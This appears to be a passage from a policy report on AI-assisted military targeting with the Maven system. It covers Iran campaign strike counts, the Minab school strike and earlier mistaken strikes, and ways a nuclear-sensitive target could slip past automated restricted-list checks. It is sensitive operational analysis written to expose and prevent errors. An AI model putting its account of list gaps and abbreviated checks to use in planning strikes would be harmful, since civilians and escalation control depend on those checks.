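The next step is to rank the targets. In late 2024 Maven gained Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic. Klare writes that commanders could then ask for lists by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes or senior commanders, and have the system rank the entries by strategic importance. People set the priorities, so the valley radar should rank near the top when the commander wants to open a route for bombers, and lower when the commander is hunting missile launchers. Klare's account does not explain how the software calculates importance, or whether anything can count against a target.

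The software then looks for the friendly unit best placed to attack and proposes routes and munitions, and an officer chooses among the options. Some of these proposals can go straight into other military systems. By 2023 Maven could generate fire missions through the Army's artillery fire-control software, and in June 2025 it was connected to the Army's flight-planning system, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, lists estimating civilian harm among the tasks that AI tools perform or assist.

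Someone must also write the target's file. Maven can sift intelligence reports and draft summaries and possible courses of action, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, 2026). Use of the language models rose sharply during the campaign, reaching about 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) on one day. For the valley radar, a draft might give its location, its function and the likely effect of losing it, and an analyst would correct the draft. Officials have not said which parts of the Joint Chiefs' target file the software fills in, so it is unclear whether a machine ever drafts the prediction of how the enemy will react.

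Faster drafting does not shorten every later stage, and vetting by the intelligence agencies can still take days. A command that goes from detection to attack within minutes must be either using a file the agencies vetted earlier or acting without their vote. The published rules allow it to strike the valley radar without that vote, because the radar is plainly military equipment.

Finally, an officer approves the attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said humans always make the final decision, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Palantir also says people select and approve the targets. After the attack, Maven can use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. The radar returns to the list if it survived; otherwise, the targets below it move up.

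Officials have given several figures for the time saved, but the figures measure different things:

| Reported saving | What became faster |
|---|---|
| Days to seconds | "Targeting timelines", which Stanley did not define for Congress |
| Weeks to hours | Synchronising targeting across Central Command's region, also from Stanley |
| Hours, sometimes days, to seconds | Unspecified processes, according to Cooper |
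| Hours to the length of a demonstration | The Maven targeting workflow that Stanley showed at a Palantir event |

The Ukrainian site Hvylya reported that sources quoted by the Washington Post described a change from weeks of battle planning to real-time operations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Post that AI lets the military develop targeting packages "at machine speed rather than human speed". His description fits the preparation of targets well, but neither account includes a measured time for one officer to examine one target.

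### What the 13,000 figure counts

Published totals for the Iran campaign often don't distinguish between nominations, approved targets and strikes. Officers may reject a nomination, or approve a target that aircraft never reach. One target may also need several strikes.

The official American total is the number of targets struck, not the number of strikes. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 8 April that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, including more than 4,000 dynamic targets that emerged in real time, according to LatestLY, an Indian news site. Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026) reports the same figures. But the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) refers to both more than 2,000 strikes on Iranian command structures and more than 2,000 command targets, as if the numbers of strikes and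 targets were equal. Breaking Defense reported Stanley's 13,000 targets as 13,000 airstrikes.

Some accounts instead give 13,500 strikes. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus article, says Maven supported almost all of the "13,500 U.S. strikes in Iran" and credits Reuters's report on the Feinberg letter. The Reuters text that Free Malaysia Today published on 21 March mentions only "thousands" of strikes over three weeks, and 13,500 would have been too high for that date, since the Pentagon counted just over 11,000 targets a week later. The number may come from another Reuters story or a later revision. More than 13,000 targets is the safer figure. Stanley's testimony that Maven and a companion data platform "enabled" those attacks does not show how much of the work on each target the software did.

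Israel's figures are even harder to compare. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, notes that the United States mostly announced targets, while Israel also announced strikes and bombs. The Israeli military reported 2,500 strikes and more than 5,000 bombs in the first days of the war, and Airwars estimated that Israel had hit around 2,000 targets in the first four days. Comparing Israel's bombs with America's targets would wrongly suggest that Israel was hitting more than twice as many places.

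The American running totals are consistent enough to show the pace of the campaign. They come from early announcements, the Pentagon's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) for the first 13 days, its edition for the first 29, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) of 6 April, the 38th day. The daily averages are approximate because officials rounded the totals.

| Days of the war | Targets struck by the end of the period | Average per day in the period |
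|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| 2 to 4 | More than 2,000 | About 330 |
| 5 to 13 | About 6,000 | About 440 |
| 14 to 29 | More than 11,000 | About 310 |
| 30 to 38 | More than 13,000 | About 220 |

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimated that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

The first day, which gets the most attention, is weak evidence for the effect of AI because planners prepare most of an opening attack in advance. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, striking more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours was a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That comparison may hold for the work a given number of staff can do in a given time, but a count of first-day targets cannot show this.

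The 4,000 dynamic targets are better evidence. They made up almost a third of the total, or a little over 100 a day, and planners could not have prepared a full file on each one before the war. But nobody has published how many dynamic targets the same staff could have handled without Maven.

The pace also fell in the last weeks before the ceasefire, while use of the software was growing. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets in Iran (Axios, cited in O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Software can speed up the search for targets, but a campaign also needs aircraft, munitions and targets worth striking. China would offer far more targets than Iran did, so a shortage of targets would slow an American campaign there less.

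The White House lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets, which together make up over a quarter of the total. In a war with a nuclear-armed state, many nuclear-sensitive targets would belong to those two groups.

### What officials have not disclosed

On 2 November 2026, eight months after the war began, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about its use of AI for targeting and its protections against civilian harm. Some of the most basic facts are still secret.

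The published total does not show how many targets Maven's users nominated. If they proposed 40,000 and officers rejected 27,000, human review had a large effect. If they proposed 13,100 and officers rejected 100, either the nominations were very good or the review was a formality. The total would be 13,000 in both cases. RUSI's researchers find the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven had produced there, and it has not released the findings of its inquiry into Minab.

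It's also unclear which AI model did what. Maven was using Claude when the war began, but the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a six-month phase-out. Stanley later gave a sworn statement in a lawsuit that the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, brought against Elon Musk's company xAI. In the statement, which concerned a version of the company's Grok model that runs inside Maven, he described forces sending more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Common Dreams reports that Stanley credited Grok with enabling this, but eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* applies the same quotation to Maven as a whole. The difference matters for tracing errors, because two language models may rank the same list differently.

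Congress may require some disclosure. According to the Foreign Policy In Focus article, a House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that support or materially influence planning, target development, weapon choice and attack recommendations. The policy would then cover nearly every step in the valley radar's case.

### Earlier systems and other countries

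American forces first used Maven against the militant group al-Shabaab in Somalia, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that its use there reduced civilian harm. American forces later used Maven in a civilian rescue operation in Afghanistan in 2021 and to plan strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. NATO bought a version in April 2025.

Israel's war in Gaza brought AI targeting to wide public attention before the Iran campaign did. In 2023 and 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported on two systems: the Gospel, which recommended buildings to attack, and Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. According to the magazine, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. This is not the number of approved targets or strikes. The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants and that Lavender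 is a database for cross-checking intelligence. Human Rights Watch warned that Israel's digital tools relied on incomplete data and inexact estimates.

China publishes much less. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) draws on official documents and technical, media and industry reports to conclude that China has used AI in the DF-26's guidance and in its radars, early-warning platforms and bombers. She expects AI to help China's missile force sift data and pass on warnings faster. This would help Chinese commanders find targets, but it doesn't show that China has a system that does everything Maven does.

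Russia and Ukraine both use AI in targeting, according to RUSI, though little is public about Russia's systems. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones in attacks on Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, as Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI note in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). AI on board a drone can help it reach its target when jamming cuts the link to its operator. This use differs from Maven's because someone has already chosen the target.

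### Does faster conventional targeting raise the nuclear risk?

Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that software that makes conventional attacks faster or more effective also affects nuclear forces, even if AI is kept away from nuclear weapons, because conventional and nuclear forces are entangled. They also expect people to become worse at checking the software's output because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces without scrutiny. A display can lead a commander towards an escalatory conclusion without recommending anything.

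They add that AI is good at puzzles, such as working out what an object is, and poor at mysteries, such as what a government intends. Software might correctly identify a warning radar but not help predict how the enemy's leaders would react to losing it. Chernavskikh and Palayer do not think AI will soon make large arsenals vulnerable to a disarming attack. They worry more about smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

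The Atlantic Council report *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) concludes that using AI in an attack does not, on its own, raise or lower the nuclear threshold, and that governments will respond to the choice of target, the damage and the casualties, whether or not software helped. The evidence includes a workshop in Washington where experts considered a drone attack in the Baltic region and ranked possible responses. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and thought it unacceptable for NATO to use a nuclear weapon's electromagnetic pulse to stop the drones. The workshop tested whether AI might tempt an opponent to use a nuclear weapon against it, but not what happens when one nuclear power's conventional strikes damage another's warning network.

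The two positions overlap, since Kunertova also thinks that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for error and miscalculation. And if escalation depends on the choice of target and the damage, software can affect it by changing how many targets a force attacks and how soon. Suppose that one in every 500 targets is nuclear-sensitive and has gone unnoticed. A force that strikes 34 targets a day will hit such a target about every two weeks. A force that strikes 340 a day, roughly the American average in Iran, will hit one about every day and a half. The enemy's threshold has not changed, but its leaders have much less time to decide whether the first strike was a mistake before the next one lands.

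Better software could also make unnoticed nuclear-sensitive targets rarer. If it cut them to one in 5,000, the faster force would hit them no more often than the slower one did. Some Chinese researchers cited by Saalman make a related argument that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about each other. No published test shows whether AI improves recognition of such targets as much as it speeds up attacks.

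American policy may not treat a conventional strike on a nuclear-sensitive target as a nuclear matter. Saalman notes that the United States promises "human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons but only "human judgement" over conventional force, which complicates the position of dual-capable systems. A conventional missile aimed at a nuclear-sensitive radar falls under the looser standard of human judgement.

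Kunertova recommends that NATO agree on escalation thresholds in advance and delegate authority for decisions that must be made quickly. Delegation makes sense for a crew defending itself against drones, but in attacks on an enemy's radars it could let a commander strike without giving ministers a chance to object.

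## Why do protected sites still get hit?

Armed forces often hit protected sites because correct information about them exists but doesn't reach the people who choose the target or fire the weapon. When American forces hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American databases still had it at its old address. In 2015 they hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that was correctly entered on the no-strike list, but the aircrew had taken off without the list. On 28 February 2026 they hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, whose record still described it as part of a naval base.

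No similar public record exists of mistaken strikes on nuclear-sensitive targets, so these cases are the closest evidence of how a restricted target list could fail. The problem is probably worse for restricted targets, because the published American rules require a final check against the no-strike list but are less strict about the restricted list.

### Belgrade, 1999

In the spring of 1999, NATO was bombing Yugoslavia to force Yugoslav troops out of Kosovo. The CIA proposed one target, the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-trading agency. On the night of 7 May, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on what its crew believed was that building. The bombs hit the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the agency, killing three Chinese journalists and wounding about 20 people.

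George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the error to Congress that July. An intelligence officer had the target agency's correct street address but not its coordinates, and none of his three maps showed its building or the embassy's current site. He estimated the position from how buildings were numbered on nearby streets, adapting a method soldiers use to locate distant landmarks. The method was far too imprecise to pick out one building in a city. Satellite pictures showed an office block with no visible flag or seal, as analysts expected.

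A check against the no-strike list should have caught the mistake, but the embassy had moved across the river in 1996 and the military and intelligence databases still gave its old location. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, but nobody had entered its address. Several offices approved the target, but later reviewers compared its file with the same faulty data, so the offices had in effect made only one check. Thomas Pickering, the diplomat who took the American findings to Beijing, called this process circular.

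One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency's headquarters, though he didn't know it was an embassy either. He told colleagues by telephone, but his doubts never reached anyone senior enough to stop the raid.

China's foreign minister told Pickering that the explanation was unconvincing, and Beijing suspended military contacts with Washington. At the time, China wasn't at war with the United States and had no reason to fear a disarming attack on its nuclear forces. If American aircraft hit a Chinese warning radar by mistake during a war over Taiwan, Chinese leaders would have much more reason to doubt an apology.

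### Kunduz, 2015

The American no-strike list correctly included the trauma hospital that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran in Kunduz. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to American and Afghan officials, most recently on 29 September 2015. Four days later an AC-130 gunship, an aircraft that circles a target while firing its cannon, shelled the main building for about half an hour and killed 42 people, by MSF's count.

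General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, summarised the military's inquiry that November. Afghan troops had asked for an attack on an intelligence compound they believed the Taliban held. The gunship's crew left early to help soldiers they thought were under fire, so they went without the usual briefing and the charts showing no-strike sites. In flight, the systems that sent video and electronic messages failed. The crew then moved farther from the city to avoid a missile threat, which made the aircraft's targeting sensors less accurate.

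When the crew entered the compound's coordinates, the sensors pointed at an open field. The crew then chose the nearest large building that matched the description from Afghan forces, which was the hospital. When the aircraft later moved closer, the sensors pointed at the right compound, but the crew kept to the building they had already chosen.

The headquarters at Bagram air base had one more chance to prevent the attack:

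| Time on 3 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 2:07 a.m. | The crew sends Bagram the hospital's coordinates as its target. Nobody there notices that they match an entry on the no-strike list. |
| 2:08 a.m. | The gunship opens fire. |
| 2:20 a.m. | An officer at Bagram takes a call from MSF saying that the hospital is under attack. |
| 2:37 a.m. | Headquarters realises the mistake. The gunship has already stopped firing. |

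Software can easily compare a set of coordinates with a list, and a working automatic check at Bagram could have stopped the attack. The crew's early departure and broken data link would then have mattered much less. But such a check protects only places whose positions are already on the list, so it could not have prevented the strike on the embassy in Belgrade, whose actual position was not listed.

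### Minab, 2026

The Minab school occupied a building that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. A fence was built between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that the watchtowers had also been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field painted on the asphalt and the walls coloured blue and pink.

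In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes at the building and recorded them in an American intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) therefore still coded the building as military when it passed the data to US Central Command. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, officers there reportedly used the data to produce coordinates without checking it against recent images. At least two missiles hit the school on the morning of 28 February. The school had just announced that it was closing because war had begun, and many parents had not yet arrived to collect their children.

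Old imagery only partly explains the strike on the Iranian primary school. The New York Times reported that the pictures used were seven years old, so from about 2019. But the school's colourful walls and football pitch were visible in 2018, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting on the Pentagon's inquiry. If both accounts are right, even the old pictures showed signs of a school. An analyst looking at a site already labelled "military" may not have looked for them.

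Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target's file, which is an optional step. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

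Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a breach of the law-of-war duty to take all feasible precautions. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its investigation into the school strike. Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The delay does not seem to come from doubt about what happened, because an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

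The death toll is less certain. A Washington Post story from 11 March, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reported at least 175 deaths. Two weeks later, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cited UN and Iranian officials for a figure of at least 168. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the Iranian total to 156. Airwars (2026) has since identified the dead by name from family, school and press accounts.

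| Source | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, March | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| Livingstone, March | At least 168 | More than 100 under 12 |
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156, including a fetus | 120 students |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123, none older than 13 |

The Airwars figure is the best-supported minimum. Airwars earlier counted 152 because it left out deaths it could not confirm independently of the Iranian government.

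### Did AI cause the Minab strike?

The false label was years old when the war began, so AI did not create the error. Maven may still have helped it go uncaught, but published accounts differ on how much.

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased review of a strike on an Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, recounts the findings. Investigators listed excessive reliance on AI as one of several contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. The newsletter's headline goes much further than these findings, and investigators did not conclude that Maven had picked the school.

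The Chinese summary describes that reliance more precisely. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on each target. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If both statements are accurate, each side assumed the other was checking. CNN's account of ignored alerts is harder to reconcile with this, although the alerts may have been in a different system from the one staff relied on.

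Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports a different view from its sources, who say the school site was a planned target and that people made the mistake. Human reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite pictures, so in this account more use of AI might have saved the school. The article does not establish whether anyone asked for that comparison.

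The commentary *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* also doubts that AI was to blame. It assumes that the whole naval compound had a single identification number in the target database, so the record stayed the same when one building became a school. This is a guess, but it is plausible because a database can be accurate about a base as a whole and still be wrong about a building inside it.

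Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried the faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, adds that software can amplify human errors, such as reading new facts as confirmation of existing beliefs. Both arguments fit the reported conduct at Central Command. But the school did not move, and planners had time to examine it before the war. If an analyst had needed 20 minutes to compare each of the 1,000 or so targets struck on the first day with a current picture, checking them all would have taken about 330 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 42 analysts. Finding those analysts may have been difficult after the staff cuts, but software did not make the check impossible.

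Maven's users may have been generating targets faster than other staff could check them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that commanders mainly use such systems to produce as many potentially valuable targets as possible. An organisation that judges its software by the number of targets it produces has little reason to build in a pause to check old records.

### Maven in Somalia and Syria

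Maven's earlier use might show whether the software makes attacks safer for civilians over many strikes. In November 2026, Airwars and the news site The Intercept published a study of Maven's introduction in Somalia. The Intercept's version is *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

American forces brought Maven's detection software to Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017, the same month it reached Iraq and Syria. Its developers had first trained it on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Shabibi finds that civilian harm rose after the software arrived. The Pentagon still classifies which strikes used it, so researchers can compare the periods before and after it arrived but not strikes with and without it.

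Maven's effect is hard to isolate because the war was changing too. In March 2017 President Trump loosened the rules for American strikes in parts of Somalia. US Africa Command reported 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If the average civilian harm per strike had stayed the same, the rise in strikes from 2017 to 2019 would have increased civilian harm by 80 percent without any change in accuracy. Maven might also have contributed to the rise by finding more targets, in which case it would be misleading to treat Maven and the number of strikes as separate causes. The study is a good reason to distrust claims that AI has made targeting more precise, but it does not show that AI caused the additional deaths.

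Software can contribute to a mistake without misidentifying anything, as one attack in Syria shows. In October 2019 American special forces were raiding the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. The Maven software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack although nobody knew who was in it. The strike killed two men and maimed their friend Barakat, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

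### How old may the information be?

The 2015 no-strike instruction limits the age of imagery used to estimate civilian harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want pictures less than 90 days old, though the limit can be extended to 180 days. They also say that this does not set a schedule for refreshing databases. An analyst could therefore use a new picture to estimate how far a blast would reach while relying on a much older record of what the building was. A target record based on seven-year-old pictures would not have broken this rule, even though the pictures would be about 28 times as old as the normal limit allows.

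A limit on the age of database records would require analysts to re-examine a vast number of places that had not changed. But without a limit, errors accumulate. If two sites in every thousand changed function each year and nobody updated their records, about 14 in every thousand would have the wrong description after seven years. An analyst checking a sample of these records would mostly find nothing wrong, which makes it tempting to stop checking.

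The same database holds records of both targets and protected places. The Joint Chiefs' instruction requires commands to keep their no-strike lists in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), and it makes a DIA division responsible for data on schools and embassies. If the database still lists a school as part of a naval base, the school is probably missing from the no-strike list too. Checking the target against that list then won't catch the error, as happened in Belgrade.

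In 2018 the DIA began work on a replacement for MIDB, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). Congress's audit office, the GAO, agreed that MIDB did not meet current needs but found that the agency had not planned well enough to involve future MARS users. By October 2024 MARS was about a year behind schedule, according to Defense One (2024). Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* later gave early 2026 as the date for full operation, with MIDB to close after that. The Decoder's account of the Minab inquiry still describes MIDB as central to American targeting and the changeover as years late. No public source establishes that MIDB has closed.

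MARS could help if it links separate intelligence systems. With such a link, the 2019 note about the school might have reached the target's file. Some targeting specialists also want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. That might well have identified the school, which had a website and visible playgrounds. It would not work for a buried cable that carries launch orders, because public services would not show it.

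### Why nuclear-sensitive targets are harder to record

American intelligence agencies watch Chinese and Russian nuclear forces much more closely than they watch Iranian schools, so their records for silos and large warning radars should be better than the record for the school in Minab. These sites are also few and hard to move, and analysts know what to look for. The greater danger for them is probably a failure like the one in Kunduz, where the record was correct but the crew did not have it.

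Mobile missiles are different because they move. After an hour, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres if roads allowed. The 90-day limit works reasonably well for a school, but even a picture taken the same morning may be useless for a launcher. A restriction can still name the brigade, but someone then has to identify which brigade a vehicle on the road belongs to.

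Dual-use assets may also change in ways that satellites can't see. The school in Minab gained a fence, new entrances and painted walls, but a DF-26 brigade that takes on a nuclear mission might gain some specialists, different software and a secure communications line, all indoors. Satellite images would still match the old record.

Secrecy can also keep correct information away from targeting staff. The note about the school stayed in a system that nobody had linked to the database. Intelligence about another country's nuclear command network often stays in separate systems on purpose, because wider access could reveal how the United States obtained it. An analyst might know that a telephone exchange carries orders to missile crews but not be allowed to tell the officer planning to bomb it. The officer could receive the restriction without the explanation, but the Joint Chiefs' rules require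 each entry on the restricted list to give a reason. A vague reason would protect the source, but a commander in a hurry could set it aside more easily.

Mistakes about nuclear-sensitive targets may also be harder to discover after a strike. Parents, journalists and commercial satellite pictures made it impossible to hide what had happened in Minab. If an American bomb cut a Chinese nuclear command cable, Beijing would know within minutes but might have good reasons to say nothing. The American database could still list the site as an ordinary telephone exchange, and planners could target a similar site the next day.

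## Where could a nuclear-sensitive target slip through an automated process?

A nuclear-sensitive target is most likely to slip through when its nuclear role is missing from the data that the software checks. Every later check relies on the same incomplete record, so an officer approves the strike in good faith. A target can also get through when the record is correct but the restriction never reaches the people attacking, as can happen with urgent strikes, allied strikes and cyber attacks. A series of individually permitted strikes can also blind an enemy's warning system.

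American manuals establish that most of these gaps exist, but how software would behave at each one is an inference.

Suppose the United States is fighting China over Taiwan, and the U.S. regional command uses software much like Maven that also checks each object against the no-strike and restricted lists before proposing it to an officer as a target.

### The asset is in no list

Suppose that in the year before a war with the United States, China builds a small hillside station to relay orders to its missile submarines, and American analysts miss it. In the second week of fighting, a satellite photographs the antennas. Software labels the site as military communications, checks the lists and finds no entry for it.

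Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, the station is an "unanticipated" target because it appears on neither the joint target list nor the restricted list. Staff must evaluate it before anyone attacks, sometimes within the current targeting cycle. By inference, the empty search result could mean either that analysts examined the station and saw no reason to restrict it, or that nobody has examined it. Software that treats both cases as permission would pass the station on to the officer.

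The published rules also make it easier to protect a suspected hospital than a suspected nuclear site. In their no-strike instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff let a command add an unverified entity to the no-strike list at once and confirm its function later. The restricted list holds only validated targets, so an analyst who suspects that the station serves submarines would have to use the standing list of sensitive entities, which commands don't have to keep.

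This failure would show in the strike log as a growing share of attacks on objects whose database records are only hours old.

### The category code names only the conventional role

If American analysts file China's large coastal radar under an air-defence code and mention its missile-warning role only in free text, the radar will appear in a search for air-defence targets but not in a search for nuclear warning sites.

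The Joint Chiefs' example of an air-defence system groups early-warning radars with missile batteries, anti-aircraft guns and airfields. This makes sense for radars that detect aircraft, but an analyst who copied the grouping could put a missile-warning radar in it.

If the radar instead has a separate record for each function, the commander might restrict the missile-warning record while the software matches a new satellite image to the air-defence record and finds no restriction. The Joint Chiefs already guard against duplicates by requiring the Defense Intelligence Agency to check no-strike entries for places with several identification numbers or names. It is an inference that a restriction could fail to carry over from one record to the other.

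Staff could find this problem before a war by searching for pairs of records a few hundred metres apart that have different codes and restrictions. They could also search for records with an air-defence code and the words "missile warning" in the free text.

### A mobile launcher has no fixed record

The Joint Chiefs describe targets such as mobile ballistic missiles as "normally known but not located". American analysts may know a great deal about a DF-26 brigade without knowing where any of its launchers is today.

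According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, the Joint Chiefs' standards divide targets into five types: facilities, individuals, virtual targets, equipment and organisations. A mobile radar is equipment, and an infantry brigade is an organisation. By the same reasoning, a DF-26 launcher would be equipment, its brigade an organisation and its garage a facility.

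Even if an American commander puts the brigade and all its garages on the restricted target list, a drone may photograph one of the launchers under a road bridge 60 kilometres away. The software then has only a vehicle type and a position, and neither matches an entry on the list.

The 2015 no-strike instruction has a similar gap. Its rules for automated list-building cover only database entries with geographic coordinates, and staff may have to add organisations and computer networks by hand. If the restricted-list software has the same limit, protection for a missile brigade could depend on someone remembering to add it.

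This problem would show up as approvals that name a type of launcher but leave its unit blank. If 30 of 40 attacks on launchers had no unit recorded, nobody could tell whether the restriction on the brigade was working.

### The ranking favours a well-connected node

A telephone exchange near the Chinese coast connects 12 air-defence batteries, six airfields and two missile brigades, one of which has a nuclear mission. Most other communications sites on the list connect four or five units. Software that counts connections gives the exchange a score of 20 and ranks it first. The link to the nuclear brigade adds one of those points.

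Nobody has published how Maven ranks targets, so this example is an inference, but software that followed the Joint Chiefs' method would probably produce similar rankings. The Joint Chiefs tell staff to look for "critical nodes" and to judge how critical a target is by four factors: its value, how soon its loss would affect the wider system, how long repairs would take, and how much it produces. Value can include political and psychological importance, so a site could rank higher because it matters a great deal to Beijing.

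The Joint Chiefs ask planners to estimate unwanted effects when they match weapons to targets, and a careful planner could object then. But by that time the nuclear-sensitive target would already be at the top of the list. The planner would also have a reason to leave it there, because the Joint Chiefs warn commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target can make a whole list ineffective.

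They also note that damage usually spreads from one system to another through shared nodes and links. The connections that make the exchange an efficient target for disrupting China's air defences would also spread the disruption to its nuclear command.

Shared nodes clustering at the top of the ranking would be a warning sign. For example, if they made up 5 percent of all nominations but 40 percent of the first 50, someone should ask what else those sites connect.

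### An urgent case gets a shorter check

Suppose an American drone crew sees a DF-26 launcher raising its missile and expects it to fire within six minutes. Formally, any restriction on the launcher's brigade still applies, and the crew's command must consider it.

In practice, the check may not be thorough. The Joint Chiefs hold urgent targets to the same general standards as others but accept that staff might describe them in less detail. When a single aircraft can both find and attack a target, they expect "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". They also advise commanders to make as many decisions as possible in advance and to let the people with the best information act. This is reasonable when a missile is about to hit an American ship, but commanders might approve strikes on "DF-26 launchers" in advance without anyone excluding the brigade with the nuclear mission.

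An enemy weapon's nuclear role can even speed up an attack on it. The Joint Chiefs include weapons of mass destruction among the targets that may need an immediate response, and say that in a major operation a commander may be able to accept more risk to civilians to attack them faster. That guidance suits a war against a state with only a few such weapons, where destroying them quickly might prevent their use. Against China, a hurried attack on a nuclear launcher would leave most of the arsenal intact and might convince Beijing that a disarming attack had begun.

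The terms can also mislead. A "time-sensitive" target needs a fast response, while a "sensitive" one needs approval from Washington. The Joint Chiefs say a target can be both, and give the example of a ballistic missile site where expected civilian harm exceeds the permitted limit. A launcher in empty hills would not resemble that example, so officers might treat it only as time-sensitive.

The crew's screen would presumably show the vehicle, its position and the time remaining, but not the restriction on striking its brigade. A similar gap occurred at Kunduz, where the gunship's crew took off without the no-strike charts. If this were happening, the records would show approvals with no list check, or with a check made after the approval.

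### An ally's list differs

An American commander might restrict strikes on a coastal radar at six in the morning. If an allied air force loaded its copy of the restricted target list at five, its software would still show the radar as unrestricted, and its missiles could destroy it at noon.

Under the Joint Chiefs' no-strike instruction, coalition units without access to the American database may receive the no-strike list through a website, email or military messages. The instruction warns that late updates increase the risk of unintended damage. It does not describe how allies receive restrictions on valid military targets, so the example applies the documented problem to a different list.

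Even lists with the same date may not match, because allies define targets differently. In NATO's joint targeting doctrine, a target can be an area, a structure, an object, a person or a group. The United States attached a reservation saying that it defines a target more narrowly, as an entity or object that performs a function for the enemy, and that it may follow its own doctrine in NATO operations. NATO could therefore restrict strikes on a forest where missile launchers patrol, while an American target list would need entries for the brigade and its vehicles. American commanders can also close an area to fire, but only as a separate step.

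The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) list the STAR instruction as secret but releasable to some foreign governments, so an ally outside that group could not find out whether American officers would have referred the same radar to Washington.

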